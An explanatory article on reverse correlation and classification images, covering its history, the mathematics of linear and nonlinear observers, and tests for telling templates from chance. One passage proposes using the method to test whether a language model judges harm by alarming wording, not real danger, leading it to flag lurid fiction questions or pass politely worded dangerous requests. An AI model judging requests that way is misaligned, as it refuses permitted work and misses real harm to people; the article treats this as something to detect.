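# Using reverse correlation to compare a model's template for a concept with people's

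## How people's answers to noise reveal what they are looking for

Reverse correlation is a technique for finding out what an observer is looking for. An experimenter shows the observer stimuli that vary at random, records the answer to each one, and then works out which random details prompted which answers. Researchers first used it to study hearing and single nerve cells, and later vision. It then became popular among social psychologists, who use it to picture what people expect a trustworthy face, or a member of some ethnic group, to look like.

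The simplest version of reverse correlation used only noise, with no underlying picture. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people 50-by-50-pixel squares of white noise, in which every pixel took a random value, and asked whether the letter S was there. None of the squares contained an S, yet the observers "firmly believed" that they saw it. When Gosselin and Schyns averaged the noise from the trials with a "yes", the result showed an S. Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, add that an S emerged for each participant separately, after 20,000 trials each.

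The S must have come from the observers' choices, because the noise contained no S. By chance, some squares have slightly more dark pixels than usual along the curve of an S, and an observer with that letter in mind says "yes" to those squares slightly more often than to the rest. Each chosen square still looks like static, but when thousands are averaged, the pixels that had no influence on the answer come out a uniform grey, while those along the curve come out darker. The result is a map of how much each pixel counted for or against a "yes". This weighting of features is the observer's *template* for the letter. A *classification image* estimates the template by taking the average of the noise patterns the observer chose, usually minus the average of those the observer rejected. Its accuracy depends on how the observer combines the features.

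This argument also applies to computer programs. Structural biologists often find images of single molecules in very noisy data by comparing each patch with a template. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that if a program selects patches of pure white noise by their likeness to a template and then averages them, the average reproduces the template. This is a hazard for biologists, who may see the molecule they expected even when the data contain none. Psychologists use the same effect to recover a person's template.

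Pure noise does not always produce such a clear picture. In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) ran three experiments on 699 undergraduates. The students first practised on real faces or letters in noise and then, without knowing it, saw 480 images of noise alone. They reported a target on about a third of these. The instructions had encouraged them to say "yes" about half the time, so some of those answers may have been guesses, but when questioned afterwards, the vast majority of students were convinced that targets had appeared. For letters, the classification image showed dark patches in the centre. For faces, it showed dark patches scattered across the image, with a bias to the left, and no recognizable face. Eyes, nose and mouth appeared only when the researchers drew an oval on every image.

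### One session, step by step

Most experimenters now supply much more than an oval. *Visualising mental representations* (2017), a primer by Brinkman, Todorov and Dotsch, describes the usual procedure. Suppose a researcher wants to see what people think a trustworthy face looks like.

The researcher starts with a *base image*, a fixed picture that underlies every stimulus in the session. For faces, this is typically an average of many photographs, blurred somewhat so that it blends with the noise. The choice of base image matters because a face with a closed mouth, for example, makes it hard to recover a template with an open one.

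Most studies in social psychology build their noise from overlapping patches of soft light and dark stripes, at five scales from broad to fine and in six orientations. White noise would also work, but most of its variation has nothing to do with faces. Each striped pattern takes 4,092 numbers to specify, and each number is a contrast that can go up or down at random. Together, these contrasts cover the kind of variation that distinguishes one face from another. However, if a template includes detail that the stripes cannot form, no number of trials will reveal it.

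On each trial, the participant sees two faces side by side and picks the one that looks more trustworthy. One is the base image with a noise pattern added. In the common design, the other is the base image with the same pattern subtracted, so it is lighter wherever the first is darker. This task is called a *two-image forced choice*, and a typical session has 300 to 1,000 trials. The participant has to choose on every trial, even though the two faces probably look almost identical in many of them.

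Researchers force the choice deliberately. In the older design, participants saw one image at a time and rated it on a four-point scale (probably male, possibly male, and so on), and researchers usually kept only the "probably" answers. This works poorly when the base image is far from the target. If the base is a Scandinavian face and the question is whether it looks Moroccan, participants will answer "probably" to hardly any of the noisy images, leaving little or nothing to average. A forced choice provides data from every trial, on the expectation that the arbitrary choices will cancel out. When the primer was written, nobody had formally compared the two designs.

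Next, software averages the noise patterns that the participant chose. It doesn't need to subtract the rejected patterns separately, because each is the negative of a chosen one, and so their average is the negative of the chosen average. Most of the noise cancels out, which leaves a very faint image. The researcher stretches its contrast to match the range of the base image and lays it over the base face, which produces a blurry grey portrait.

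The stretching can mislead because it amplifies everything in the average, including leftover random noise. If the researcher stretches each participant's image separately, someone who clicked almost at random gets a portrait about as vivid as anyone else's. Stretching all the images by the same factor avoids this because a weak signal stays weak, and the portrait looks much like the base face. Researchers also average over groups of participants, which assumes that the people in a group share roughly one template.

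Finally, to describe what the portrait looks like, researchers usually recruit a second set of people to rate it. These people are the *judges*, and those whose choices generated the image are the *producers*. Ratner, Dotsch and colleagues (2014) used separate producers and judges to study favouritism towards one's own group. They had people estimate numbers of dots, told each of them at random that they were an "over-estimator" or an "under-estimator", and then asked them to pick out faces of one type or the other. The experimenters had invented both groups, so neither had a characteristic face, but the judges generally rated the portraits of the producers' own group more favourably.

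### Where the method came from

Roop and colleagues trace the technique to the study of neurons, where physiologists present a rich random stimulus and relate the cell's responses to it. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, recounts the separate origin of the branch that uses people's answers. In 1965 a "frustrated" graduate student, evidently Ahumada himself, needed a thesis topic. The heads of his laboratory suggested tape-recording a standard hearing experiment, in which listeners report whether a tone is present in noise, and then searching the recordings for whatever had led to each answer. At first the tones were too faint for him to find in the recordings. He narrowed the noise, and he played the same tape to the listener repeatedly and averaged the ratings to reduce the effect of *internal noise*, the variation in an observer's responses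 to the same stimulus.

Ahumada and Lovell (1971) replaced the tape with sounds from a computer, which gave them exact control over the energy at each frequency, and related those energies to the listeners' ratings. Energy at some frequencies counted against hearing a tone, and the weights differed between trials with a tone and trials without one. The simple theory of the time, that listeners used a single filter tuned to the tone, predicted neither result.

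The first visual classification images came a quarter of a century later. In Ahumada's 1996 experiment, the observer saw two short lines end to end and judged whether the right one was level with the left or one pixel higher. The left line never moved, so an ideal observer would ignore it. Ahumada served as the observer for 1,600 trials, and the resulting classification image had weights on both sides. He had been comparing the two lines, presumably because he could not be sure exactly where on the screen he was looking. The method is meant to reveal cases like this, in which an observer does a task reasonably well while relying on something other than what the task requires.

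Mangini and Biederman (2004) later applied the method to faces in *Making the ineffable explicit*. They asked observers to sort noisy faces as male or female, as happy or unhappy, or as Tom Cruise or John Travolta. The observers did not know that each task used a single face, midway between the two options, and that only the noise changed. The researchers averaged the noise for each answer and laid the difference between the two averages over that face. This produced what they called excellent prototypes of each class.

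Social psychology adopted the method in 2008 with a study of prejudice in the Netherlands, where Moroccans are a stigmatised minority whom many associate with crime. Dotsch and colleagues (2008), in *Ethnic Out-Group Faces Are Biased in the Prejudiced Mind*, suspected that prejudice affects how people picture members of the group. They measured each participant's prejudice with the Implicit Association Test, using how strongly people linked Moroccan names with good or bad things. The participants then repeatedly chose the more Moroccan-looking of two blurry faces. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Prejudice Affects Perception of Ethnic Minority Faces*, a separate group rated the resulting portraits, and those from the more prejudiced participants looked more criminal and less trustworthy, even though the choosing task had never mentioned crime or trust.

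### Why psychologists wanted it

Researchers usually study what makes a face look dominant by guessing at a feature, such as the jaw, then varying it and collecting ratings. But there are endless features to vary, and it is unclear even what counts as a single feature. *Visualising mental representations* notes that the feature could be the mouth, a single lip, or the corner of the lip. Reverse correlation does not require researchers to choose features in advance. When Dotsch and Todorov (2012) used it to study dominance, the dominant face stood out sharply from its background, while the submissive one almost blended in. Few researchers would have thought to test contrast around the outline of the head, and a study using photographs or computer-generated faces would probably have missed it.

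The choice of base image and noise limits this freedom in advance, but it is still far greater than a questionnaire allows. It also explains why the method is called "reverse" correlation. The participant decides what the signal is and the experimenter has to find out what it was, whereas in a normal detection experiment the experimenter sets the signal and checks whether the participant finds it.

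The method may also reveal what people cannot or will not report. Mangini and Biederman began with something people cannot report. Everyone can tell a man's face from a woman's at a glance, but hardly anyone can explain how. The Dutch study is about something people will not report. Few people will volunteer that they picture Moroccans as criminals, and asking them directly about crime may itself suggest the idea. Choosing between two noisy faces involves no mention of crime, so the hope is that whatever appears in the portrait came from the participant. However, participants may notice what they are choosing, and a portrait that matches a stereotype does not prove that they would have hidden it if asked.

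### The same question about a model

Experimenters can also vary features other than pixels. The set of dimensions they vary at random is called the *feature space*. In *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues, 2014), these dimensions were the numbers that a computer vision program uses to describe the edges, shapes and colours in an image. The researchers drew 150,000 random points, turned each back into a picture, and asked online workers whether they saw, for example, a car. The average of the "yes" points for cars showed a vehicle-like object on a dark road under a lighter sky. When used to classify real photographs, such templates did better than chance, though very unevenly. With features from a neural network, the template for televisions reached an average precision of 23.8 per cent, against 2.6 by chance, while the one for bottles reached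 only 6.0, against 4.5. The template for sports balls also differed between countries. Workers in India produced a red ball and workers in the United States a brown or orange one, which the researchers attributed to cricket in India and to basketball and American football in the United States. Presumably both groups would accept all of these as sports balls.

One of those groups could instead be an AI model, and the concept could be harm rather than a ball. A language model and a panel of people might sort a thousand ordinary requests into harmful and harmless and agree on nearly all of them, even if the people judge by how likely someone is to get hurt and the model by how alarming the wording is. The two go together in ordinary cases, so the difference might not show until someone makes a politely worded request for something dangerous, or asks a lurid question about the plot of a crime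 novel, and by then the model may already be in use. Reverse correlation is a way to look for such a gap beforehand, using only responses. An experimenter could vary the features of a request at random, give the same variations to the model and to people, and compare the two templates. This requires neither access to the model's internal workings nor trust in its own account of its reasons. It does require a feature space in which both the model and people can be tested, and a way to tell a real difference between templates from one produced by chance in the noise.

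## What the averaged noise estimates, and when it fails

Most users of reverse correlation assume, often without saying so, that the observer is *linear*, meaning that the observer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and responds "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Averaging the noise provably recovers a linear observer's template. Real observers depart from this ideal, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that produce a wrong or blank picture.

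### The linear observer

Suppose that on each trial an experimenter changes m features of a stimulus by random amounts. Call the list of amounts n, and the list of the observer's weights w. The amounts are independent of one another, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The observer computes

w·n = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₘnₘ

and answers r = +1 ("yes") if the sum is above zero, or r = −1 ("no") if it is below. Doubling every weight would not change a single answer, so only the proportions between the weights matter. It is convenient to scale them so that their squares add up to 1, which gives w a length of 1.

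The experimenter multiplies each noise pattern by +1 if the answer was "yes" and by −1 if it was "no", then averages the results. In a two-image forced choice, this is the same as averaging the chosen patterns.

Ahumada proved that such averages point in the direction of w. The idea is to split each noise pattern into a part that lies along w and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along w affects the weighted sum, and therefore the answer. When the features are independent and Gaussian, the part at right angles has no connection with the answer, so it averages out to zero. The part along w does not. It is positive when the answer is +1 and negative when the answer is −1, so multiplying it by the answer always makes it positive. What remains is the average size of a Gaussian number without its sign, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times σ. Over many trials, then,

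average of r × n ≈ 0.80 × σ × w

As an example, imagine a moderator who sorts requests to a chatbot into harmful and harmless. Three features vary at random with a standard deviation of 1: how dangerous the request is, how alarming its wording is, and how long it is. The moderator's weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Four trials might go like this:

| Trial | Danger | Alarming wording | Length | Weighted sum | Harmful? |
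|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | yes |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.20 | yes |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.7 | −0.44 | no |
| 4 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.90 | no |

Reversing the signs in the two "no" rows and averaging each column gives 0.45 for danger, 0.25 for wording and 0.30 for length. The 0.30 is due to chance, because the moderator ignores length. With enough trials, the three averages approach 0.64, 0.48 and 0, the true weights multiplied by 0.80.

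### Inconsistent answers shorten the template

A simple model of an observer's internal noise adds a Gaussian error to the weighted sum on every trial. If the standard deviation of this error is γ times that of the weighted sum, the average shrinks by a factor of √(1 + γ²). When the two standard deviations are equal (γ = 1), the average's length falls from 0.80 to 0.56, and the moderator's averages become 0.45, 0.34 and 0.

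Random clicking has a similar effect. If the moderator flips a coin on half of the trials, those trials contribute nothing on average, which halves the estimate to 0.32, 0.24 and 0. In both cases the estimated template gets shorter but keeps its direction, so danger still counts for a third more than wording.

Comparisons between two observers should therefore use the directions of their templates, not the lengths. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input has no internal noise, so its average will be longer than a person's even if their weights are identical. The length also does not show why someone was inconsistent. Ahumada measures internal noise by presenting the same noise twice and counting how often the answers agree. An unbiased observer whose internal noise equals the external noise would give the same answer on two-thirds of the repeats.

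### Trials with a real signal

In many experiments, half of the stimuli contain a real target. The answers then depend partly on the target, and averaging whole stimuli would put the target into the picture regardless of what the observer was looking for. Experimenters therefore average only the noise, and they do so separately for the four combinations of stimulus and answer:

template ≈ (hits − misses) + (false alarms − correct rejections)

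Each word here stands for the average noise on trials of that kind. A hit is a correct "yes", a miss is a wrong "no", a false alarm is a wrong "yes", and a correct rejection is a correct "no".

Ahumada showed that all four averages lie along w but differ in length, and that the rarer answer to a given stimulus gives the longer average. If an observer without internal noise gives a false alarm on 16 per cent of the trials without a target, the noise on those trials averages about 1.5σ in the direction of the template, because it takes unusual noise to cause a mistake. The noise on correct rejections averages only 0.3σ in the opposite direction. Ahumada had noticed in his first images that the error trials gave clearer pictures, so he subtracted averages rather than sums. He called the decision arbitrary, but later found it nearly optimal. Adding the two differences with equal weight is also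 nearly optimal if both kinds of stimulus are equally common and lead to equally many errors. Otherwise, the more frequent and more error-prone kind should get more weight.

### When features vary together

So far the features have varied independently. But in noise made of soft stripes, neighbouring pixels become lighter and darker together, so a pixel that the observer ignores can seem to matter because its neighbour affects the observer's responses. Suppose that length has a correlation of 0.5 with danger in the moderator's requests. The averages then settle at 0.64, 0.48 and 0.32, and the moderator appears to use length. More trials would not help, because the averages converge on the wrong values.

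The remedy is to undo the correlations. Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, asked people to find a faint blob in backgrounds that ranged from static to something like clouds. They multiplied each noise pattern by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together, and then applied the four-part formula. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, point out that a correction of this kind is equivalent to ordinary least-squares regression. Apart from a scaling factor, the estimate is

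(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr

where each row of X holds the noise from one trial and r is the list of answers. Regression estimates what each feature contributes while the others stay the same, so it would return the moderator's weight on length to zero.

This works poorly when two features almost always change together, because hardly any trials show which of them mattered. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* reports more variable classification images for its most heavily filtered noise and attributes the variability to instability in the inverse covariance matrix.

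### Answers that do not follow a sharp threshold

For most real observers, the chance of a "yes" probably climbs gradually as the weighted sum rises and flattens out at both ends, rather than jumping at an exact point. Simoncelli, Paninski and colleagues (2004), in *Characterization of Neural Responses with Stochastic Stimuli*, explain why this usually does no harm. They write about nerve cells, whose electrical pulses, or spikes, correspond to a "yes". The curve that connects the weighted sum to the chance of a response can have any shape, including one with jumps, as long as the noise that led to responses has a different average from the noise as a whole. A curve that only rises meets this requirement.

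The noise must also be spherically symmetric, meaning that a pattern of a given overall strength is equally likely to point in any direction in the feature space. Every pattern that leans to one side of w then has an equally likely mirror image that leans to the other side and has the same weighted sum. Both are equally likely to get a "yes", so the parts perpendicular to w cancel in the average.

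Independent Gaussian features of equal variance satisfy this condition, but other popular kinds of noise do not. Simoncelli and colleagues simulated a cell's responses to noise that changed one feature at a time, and to noise that drew each feature uniformly from a range. Both kinds of noise gave estimates that pointed in the wrong direction, and more data would not have corrected them.

The moderator example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that each feature can only be +1 or −1, as when a request either contains an alarming phrase or does not. Danger then adds or subtracts 0.8 and wording adds or subtracts only 0.6, so danger determines every answer. The averages are 1 for danger and 0 for wording, so wording appears to have no weight in the moderator's decisions.

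Internal noise makes the estimate more accurate here. If the moderator's weighted sum has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, a sum of 0.2 no longer guarantees a "yes", and wording sometimes decides the answer. The averages become 0.50 and 0.34, a ratio of 0.68, which is fairly close to the true 0.75. A perfectly consistent model could therefore appear to ignore a feature that people with the same weights appear to use. The problem is smaller when many features each contribute a little, because no single one can then determine the answer.

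### Observers who do not use a single weighted sum

Even for a nonlinear observer, the average of r × n under independent Gaussian noise equals σ² times the average slope of the expected answer (Stein's lemma). The slope is how much the expected answer rises when a feature increases slightly. For a linear observer, the slopes are proportional to the weights for every stimulus. For other observers, the slopes can differ between stimuli, and their average may not describe the response to any particular stimulus.

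An observer looking for the first letter of the alphabet might accept either "A" or "a". Their classification image would show the two shapes on top of each other. Another observer might use the overlaid shapes as a single template and look for as much of both as possible. The two observers would respond quite differently to a clear "a" with no trace of an "A", yet their classification images could look the same. Similarly, a model that calls a request harmful if it is either violent or fraudulent could produce the same classification image as a model that adds up the violence and the fraud.

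Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, found a way to tell such observers apart. They tested whether people represent a category by one summary, called a prototype, or by several stored examples. On each trial, a white square appeared in noise at one of four places, and the participant said whether it was above or below the centre of the screen. Someone with a single template for "above" would look for light at both upper places together. Someone with several templates would compare the stimulus separately with a square at the upper left and a square at the upper right, then combine the two matches.

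Gold and colleagues averaged the noise separately for each combination of true position and answer, eight in all. A single average for each answer would have shown light upper squares and dark lower ones under both strategies. With a single template, it makes no difference whether the square was really on the left or the right, but with several templates, the noise at the square's own position counts for more. This is because the combining rule magnifies strong matches before adding them, so the position that already matches best dominates the total.

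The simulations confirmed this. The square's own position had the same weight as the position beside it when the model used a single template, and about 2.5 times as much when it used several. Four people did 4,000 trials each, and their ratio was also about 2.5. The two strategies usually predict the same answer, but on 135 trials they strongly predicted opposite ones. On 113 of these, the participants gave the answer that the model with several templates predicted.

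A second task gave less clear results. Three people sorted striped patches by the width of the stripes, which could tilt left or right. The single-template model again failed to reproduce the pattern in their averages, but the several-template model predicted their individual answers only slightly better. The several-template model also predicted sensitivity to a much wider range of widths and tilts than people showed. The experiments are good evidence against a single prototype in these tasks, but they do not establish what people store instead. The analysis also needs a real signal to sort the trials by, so it could not be done on the pure noise in which people saw an S.

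Averaging also works poorly for an observer who responds to a pattern wherever it appears. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* describes the usual model, in which the observer sweeps one template across the search area and picks the place with the strongest response. If such an observer only answers "yes" or "no", each "yes" may come from a different place, and averaging smears the pattern across the area. If the pattern contains as much dark as light, as stripes do, the result is close to uniform grey.

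Tjan and Nandy's remedy, which Abbey and Eckstein mention, is to put a real target at a known position and examine the noise around it on the trials that the observer got wrong. Another option is to change the feature space. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* averages the power spectra of the noise patterns instead of their pixels. A power spectrum records how much of each stripe width and orientation an image contains, regardless of where the stripes are, so a pattern should affect it in much the same way wherever it appears. The result shows which stripes mattered, but not how they fit together into a shape.

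### When the average is blank

An observer who is not guessing can still produce a blank average. Suppose someone reports a line whether it is lighter or darker than its background. If a noise pattern prompts a "yes", so does its negative, and the two cancel in the average. Simoncelli and colleagues give the example of complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond this way in the standard model.

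The two-image forced choice is especially unsuited to this observer. If the stimuli are pure noise, the two images match the line equally well, one in light and the other in dark, so the observer has to guess and no later analysis can recover the template. If the base image already contains a faint light line, noise that lightens the line improves the match and noise that darkens it worsens the match, so the average shows a light line. The same observer's average would show a dark line if the base image contained a faint dark one.

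If the observer says "yes" or "no" to single images, *spike-triggered covariance* can recover much of what the average loses. This technique examines how widely the noise patterns vary among the "yes" trials, rather than where their average lies. If nᵢ is the noise on the i-th of N "yes" trials and n̄ is their average, the analyst computes

C = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (nᵢ − n̄)(nᵢ − n̄)ᵀ

The analyst computes the covariance matrix of the noise on "yes" trials only, compares it with the covariance of all the noise, and looks for the directions in feature space where the two differ most. Suppose a person looking for a line says "yes" whenever the match between the noise and their template is more than one standard deviation from zero, in either direction. The "yes" patterns still average zero, but their variance along the template is about 2.5 times that of the noise as a whole, and their variance in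 every other direction is unchanged. If the variance along a direction is unusually low and the average has not shifted, contrast in that direction counts against a "yes" whether it is light or dark.

Simoncelli and colleagues tested this on a simulated complex cell that squared its matches with two striped patterns and added the results. After 50,000 stimuli with 48 features each and 4,500 spikes, two directions had clearly higher variance than the other 46, and together they defined the plane containing the cell's two patterns. The same approach should distinguish an observer who accepts either "A" or "a" from one with a single overlaid template. For the first observer, some "yes" patterns resemble one letter and some the other, so they vary more than usual along the direction that separates the two.

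The technique is reliable only with Gaussian noise, which is a stricter condition than spherical symmetry. It does not show whether a line should be light or dark, and when there are two patterns, it finds the plane they lie in rather than the patterns. It also requires estimating far more numbers. For the 50-by-50-pixel squares in which people saw an S, the matrix has over three million distinct entries. A less demanding version considers each feature separately. *Noise, multisensory integration, and previous response in perceptual disambiguation* used it with an ambiguous display that seemed either to bounce or to stream, comparing both the average brightness and the average squared deviation at each point in the noise. This can reveal that contrast at a point matters, but not which points work together.

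### Three meanings of "template"

In these calculations, a template is a set of decision weights. The word can also suggest a picture stored in memory, or a probability distribution that represents the observer's sense of which examples are common and which are rare. The title of the psychologists' primer, *Visualising mental representations*, suggests a stored picture.

The weights people use to do a task can be very different from their mental picture of a concept. Ahumada notes that the ideal weights for telling two signals apart in white noise are one signal minus the other. For the letters E and F, this leaves only the bottom stroke of the E. Someone who knows exactly what an E looks like and uses these weights would produce a classification image of one horizontal line. Likewise, if participants sort faces into male and female, the classification image will lack the features that both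 kinds of face share, however well the participants remember them.

The weights also don't show what is typical. Suppose that 5 in 100 harmful requests name a poison, compared with 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Naming a poison is then 50 times as common in harmful requests, so a sensible moderator gives it a lot of weight. But 95 per cent of harmful requests don't name a poison, so a typical one does not. A better way to find out what an observer considers typical is to use the observer's choices to generate examples from the observer's distribution for the concept.

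A classification image can therefore support a claim about decision weights, if the observer is close enough to linear and the noise is suitable. Inferring what someone has stored requires further argument. Gold and colleagues made such an argument by stating two theories of storage precisely enough to predict different averages.

### One observer, one task, one kind of noise

Even the decision weights may depend on the noise as well as the observer. Neri (2015), in *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, asked ten people to detect a small patch of vertical stripes. The target and task stayed the same, but the noise varied among four kinds: random pixels, random vertical bars, stripes of random orientation and stripes of random width. The kinds appeared in random order, so participants could not prepare for a particular one. Each person did about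 3,300 trials with each kind.

Neri checked whether people behaved like linear observers. If they did, the noise from displays with the target and from displays without it should produce the same template, and an analysis of covariance should find no further structure. The results passed both tests for all four kinds of noise, yet no single linear template could explain the results from all four. With orientation noise, horizontal stripes counted against the target about as strongly as vertical stripes counted for it, but the template from pixel noise contained no horizontal stripes.

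A slightly more complicated model, which divides the match with the vertical target by the combined strength of the vertical and horizontal stripes in the image, did much better. With no adjustable settings, it explained 94 per cent of the variance in the average templates from the three simpler kinds of noise. It explained only 27 per cent for pixel noise, which Neri attributes to measurement noise. This nonlinear model passes the same tests of linearity that people passed, so passing them with each kind of noise separately does not show that an observer is linear.

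Seemingly minor details of the task can also affect the template. Neri also had people distinguish vertical stripes from horizontal ones, with examples of the vertical target always in view above and below the stimulus. Their templates contained only vertical stripes, although the ideal strategy uses both orientations. When Neri added horizontal examples at the sides, all five new participants gave horizontal stripes a negative weight. A sixth participant, who had already done the earlier version, did not, perhaps because she kept to her old strategy.

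An experimenter comparing a model with people should therefore give both the same task and the same noise, preferably more than one kind. In Neri's study, a simple linear template matched people's results well when the noise was random pixels or vertical bars, but not when it was orientation noise.

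## Telling a template from chance

Averaging noise always produces a picture, even when there is no template to find. If someone chooses between the noisy faces by tossing a coin, the resulting picture will still look like a person, because the base image does. Leftover noise may give the face a heavy brow or a slight smile, and the picture alone doesn't show that these features arose by chance.

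Showing the portrait to judges does not solve the problem. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images* (2019) that judges, like researchers, can read meaning into random noise. Judges' ratings also depend on what else they see, so they rate a male portrait differently among female portraits than among other male ones.

### Testing each pixel

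One approach is to test whether each pixel's average is further from zero than would be expected by chance. If the answers are random, the average of T noise values with a standard deviation of σ has a standard deviation of σ/√T. Dividing a pixel's average by σ/√T gives its z-score, which is its distance from zero in standard deviations. But testing many pixels produces many false positives. A researcher who tests 4,275 pixels at the usual 5 per cent level can expect about 214 to pass by chance.

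The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of pixels. This is too strict for a smooth image, in which neighbouring pixels rise and fall together and there are far fewer than 4,275 separate chances of a false alarm. Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images*, therefore turned to random field theory, which describes the peaks of smooth random surfaces. In their pixel test, the researcher smooths the classification image with a Gaussian filter and then asks how high its highest peak would be if the answers were random. For a high threshold t, and ignoring the edges of the image,

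P(highest z > t) ≈ R × 4 ln 2 / (2π)^(3/2) × t × e^(−t²/2)

R is the area searched, in pixels, divided by the square of the filter's width at half its height. It is roughly the number of separate blobs that would fit into the area.

*Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults* used this test on 4,275 pixels, after smoothing with a filter whose standard deviation was 3 pixels. That filter is about 7 pixels wide at half its height, so R is about 86. The formula gives a threshold just under 4 when it allows for both light and dark peaks, compared with 4.4 for Bonferroni. No pixel in any participant's image reached significance.

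The researchers then averaged the images within each age group, after checking that individual images resembled the group average. The mean correlations between individual images and the group average included 0.33 and 0.22. Each person's image presumably contributed to the average, which would inflate these correlations. In a group of about 30 people, an image of pure noise would correlate at about 0.18 with an average that included it.

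Chauvin and colleagues' second test, the cluster test, detects large patches instead of high peaks. The researcher sets a lower threshold, keeps the connected patches of pixels above it, and uses the theory to calculate how large a patch must be to be unlikely by chance. This test suits broad, weak features, such as a slightly darker cheek, while the pixel test suits small, strong ones, such as a pupil.

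Both tests show where the signal is, which is their main attraction. But the researcher has to choose a filter, a test and, for clusters, a threshold. Each choice reflects a guess about how the signal is spread. Trying several combinations and reporting the best one raises the false alarm rate above 5 per cent.

### One score for the whole image

Inconsistent answers shorten an observer's average, so its length is evidence of how consistently the observer responded. Brinkman and colleagues turned this into a score called *infoVal*, short for informational value. If p₁ to p_I are the pixel values of the averaged noise, the length of the image is

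x = √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p_I²)

The researcher then simulates 10,000 participants who choose at random between the same pairs of images, computes the length of each one's average, and compares:

infoVal = (x_observed − median of x_simulated) / (1.4826 × MAD of x_simulated)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the simulated lengths from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the distribution is bell-shaped. An infoVal of 3 therefore means the image is about three standard deviations longer than a typical random one. Brinkman and colleagues treat scores above 1.96 as significant.

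The comparison is necessary because even random answers give an image with a length above zero. After T trials, each feature's average misses zero by about σ/√T, and over m independent features these errors add up to a length of about σ√(m/T), which is 2.02σ for 4,092 features and 1,000 trials. A perfectly consistent linear observer adds 0.80σ in the direction of the template. Because this is at right angles to nearly all of the leftover noise, the total length is √(2.02² + 0.80²) = 2.17 times σ, only 7 or 8 per cent longer than an image from random answers. The difference is still easy to detect, because random lengths vary by only about 0.02σ. The formula is not exact for striped noise, whose pixels are not independent, but simulation gives the correct lengths.

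Brinkman and colleagues first tested the score on simulated participants who chose at random on a fixed share of trials and picked the brighter of two noise patterns on the rest. With 1,000 trials, every participant scored above 1.96 when at most half of their answers were random. When 75 per cent were random, 56 per cent of participants scored above 1.96. When all were random, 4.8 per cent did, close to the intended false-positive rate of 5 per cent.

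They then recruited 151 people, 62 in a laboratory and 89 online, who each did 1,000 trials. Some chose the face that looked more male, and others the face that looked more female. Only 68 per cent of the laboratory participants and 54 per cent of the online ones scored above 1.96. For about four people in ten, the score could not rule out random choice, even though most people can easily tell a man's face from a woman's.

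InfoVal did correlate with other signs of quality. People rated portraits with higher scores as more masculine or feminine, depending on which the portrait was meant to show, and the score explained 36 per cent of the variance in these ratings. Among 67 people who repeated the task a few days later, it explained 63 per cent of the variance in how well their two images matched. Very fast responders tended to score low. However, a low score does not prove carelessness, because a conscientious participant with no clear picture in mind would also score low. The score also does not show when someone's attention lapsed. *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* presents separate checks, using data from 12 studies, for effects of trial order and for participants who do not follow the instructions.

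### A correction that needed correcting

Soon after infoVal appeared, Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, reported that the published code differed from the formula. It measured length by adding up the absolute values of the pixels instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This made little difference because the two measures correlated at 0.995. The code also appeared to omit the constant 1.4826. Schmitz and colleagues made what they believed were corrections to both and reran the first simulation. The false alarm rate fell from .041 to .006, and the share of participants detected when 75 per cent of responses were random fell from .553 to .302.

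But the original code already included the constant. It is written in R, a statistical programming language whose MAD function multiplies by 1.4826 by default. Schmitz and colleagues had therefore applied the constant twice, which made every score about a third too small. A score of 1.96 on their version corresponded to about 2.9 on the original. Their results fit this explanation. With the original code and a cut-off of 3, the false alarm rate was .005 and the detection rate .282, almost the same as their "corrected" figures for 1.96.

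The original cut-off therefore works roughly as Brinkman and colleagues intended, and the detection rate is lower because the cut-off is stricter. The episode may still have affected other studies. Ron Dotsch, who maintains rcicr, the free software that many of these studies use, accepted the change in 2019. Scores from any version that applied the constant twice are too low, so researchers who used them to exclude participants will have excluded too many. Later code applies the constant once and uses the square root of the sum of squares. The current manual, Dotsch's *rcicr* (2026), gives 1.96 as a possible cut-off.

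### When judges see one portrait per group

Most reverse correlation studies in social psychology test whether two groups of producers picture something differently. Researchers usually average the noise within each group, because group portraits are much clearer than individual ones, and then ask judges to rate one portrait per group. *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone and colleagues, 2020) showed that this procedure produces too many Type I errors, in which a study finds an effect where there is none.

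All the judges rate the same two images, one from each group of producers. The images will differ slightly even if the groups do not, because different people happened to be in each group. Hundreds of judges may then notice the same accidental difference, and their agreement counts as strong evidence in the statistical test. But the question was about the producers, and the test includes no information about how much producers vary.

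Suppose a researcher randomly splits 100 producers into two groups of 50 and asks everyone for a trustworthy face. Any difference between the two group portraits is then due to chance. Assume that the individual portraits' true average trustworthiness ratings, on a seven-point scale, have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a group portrait looks about as trustworthy as the average of the portraits that went into it. The difference between the two group portraits then has a standard deviation of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 points.

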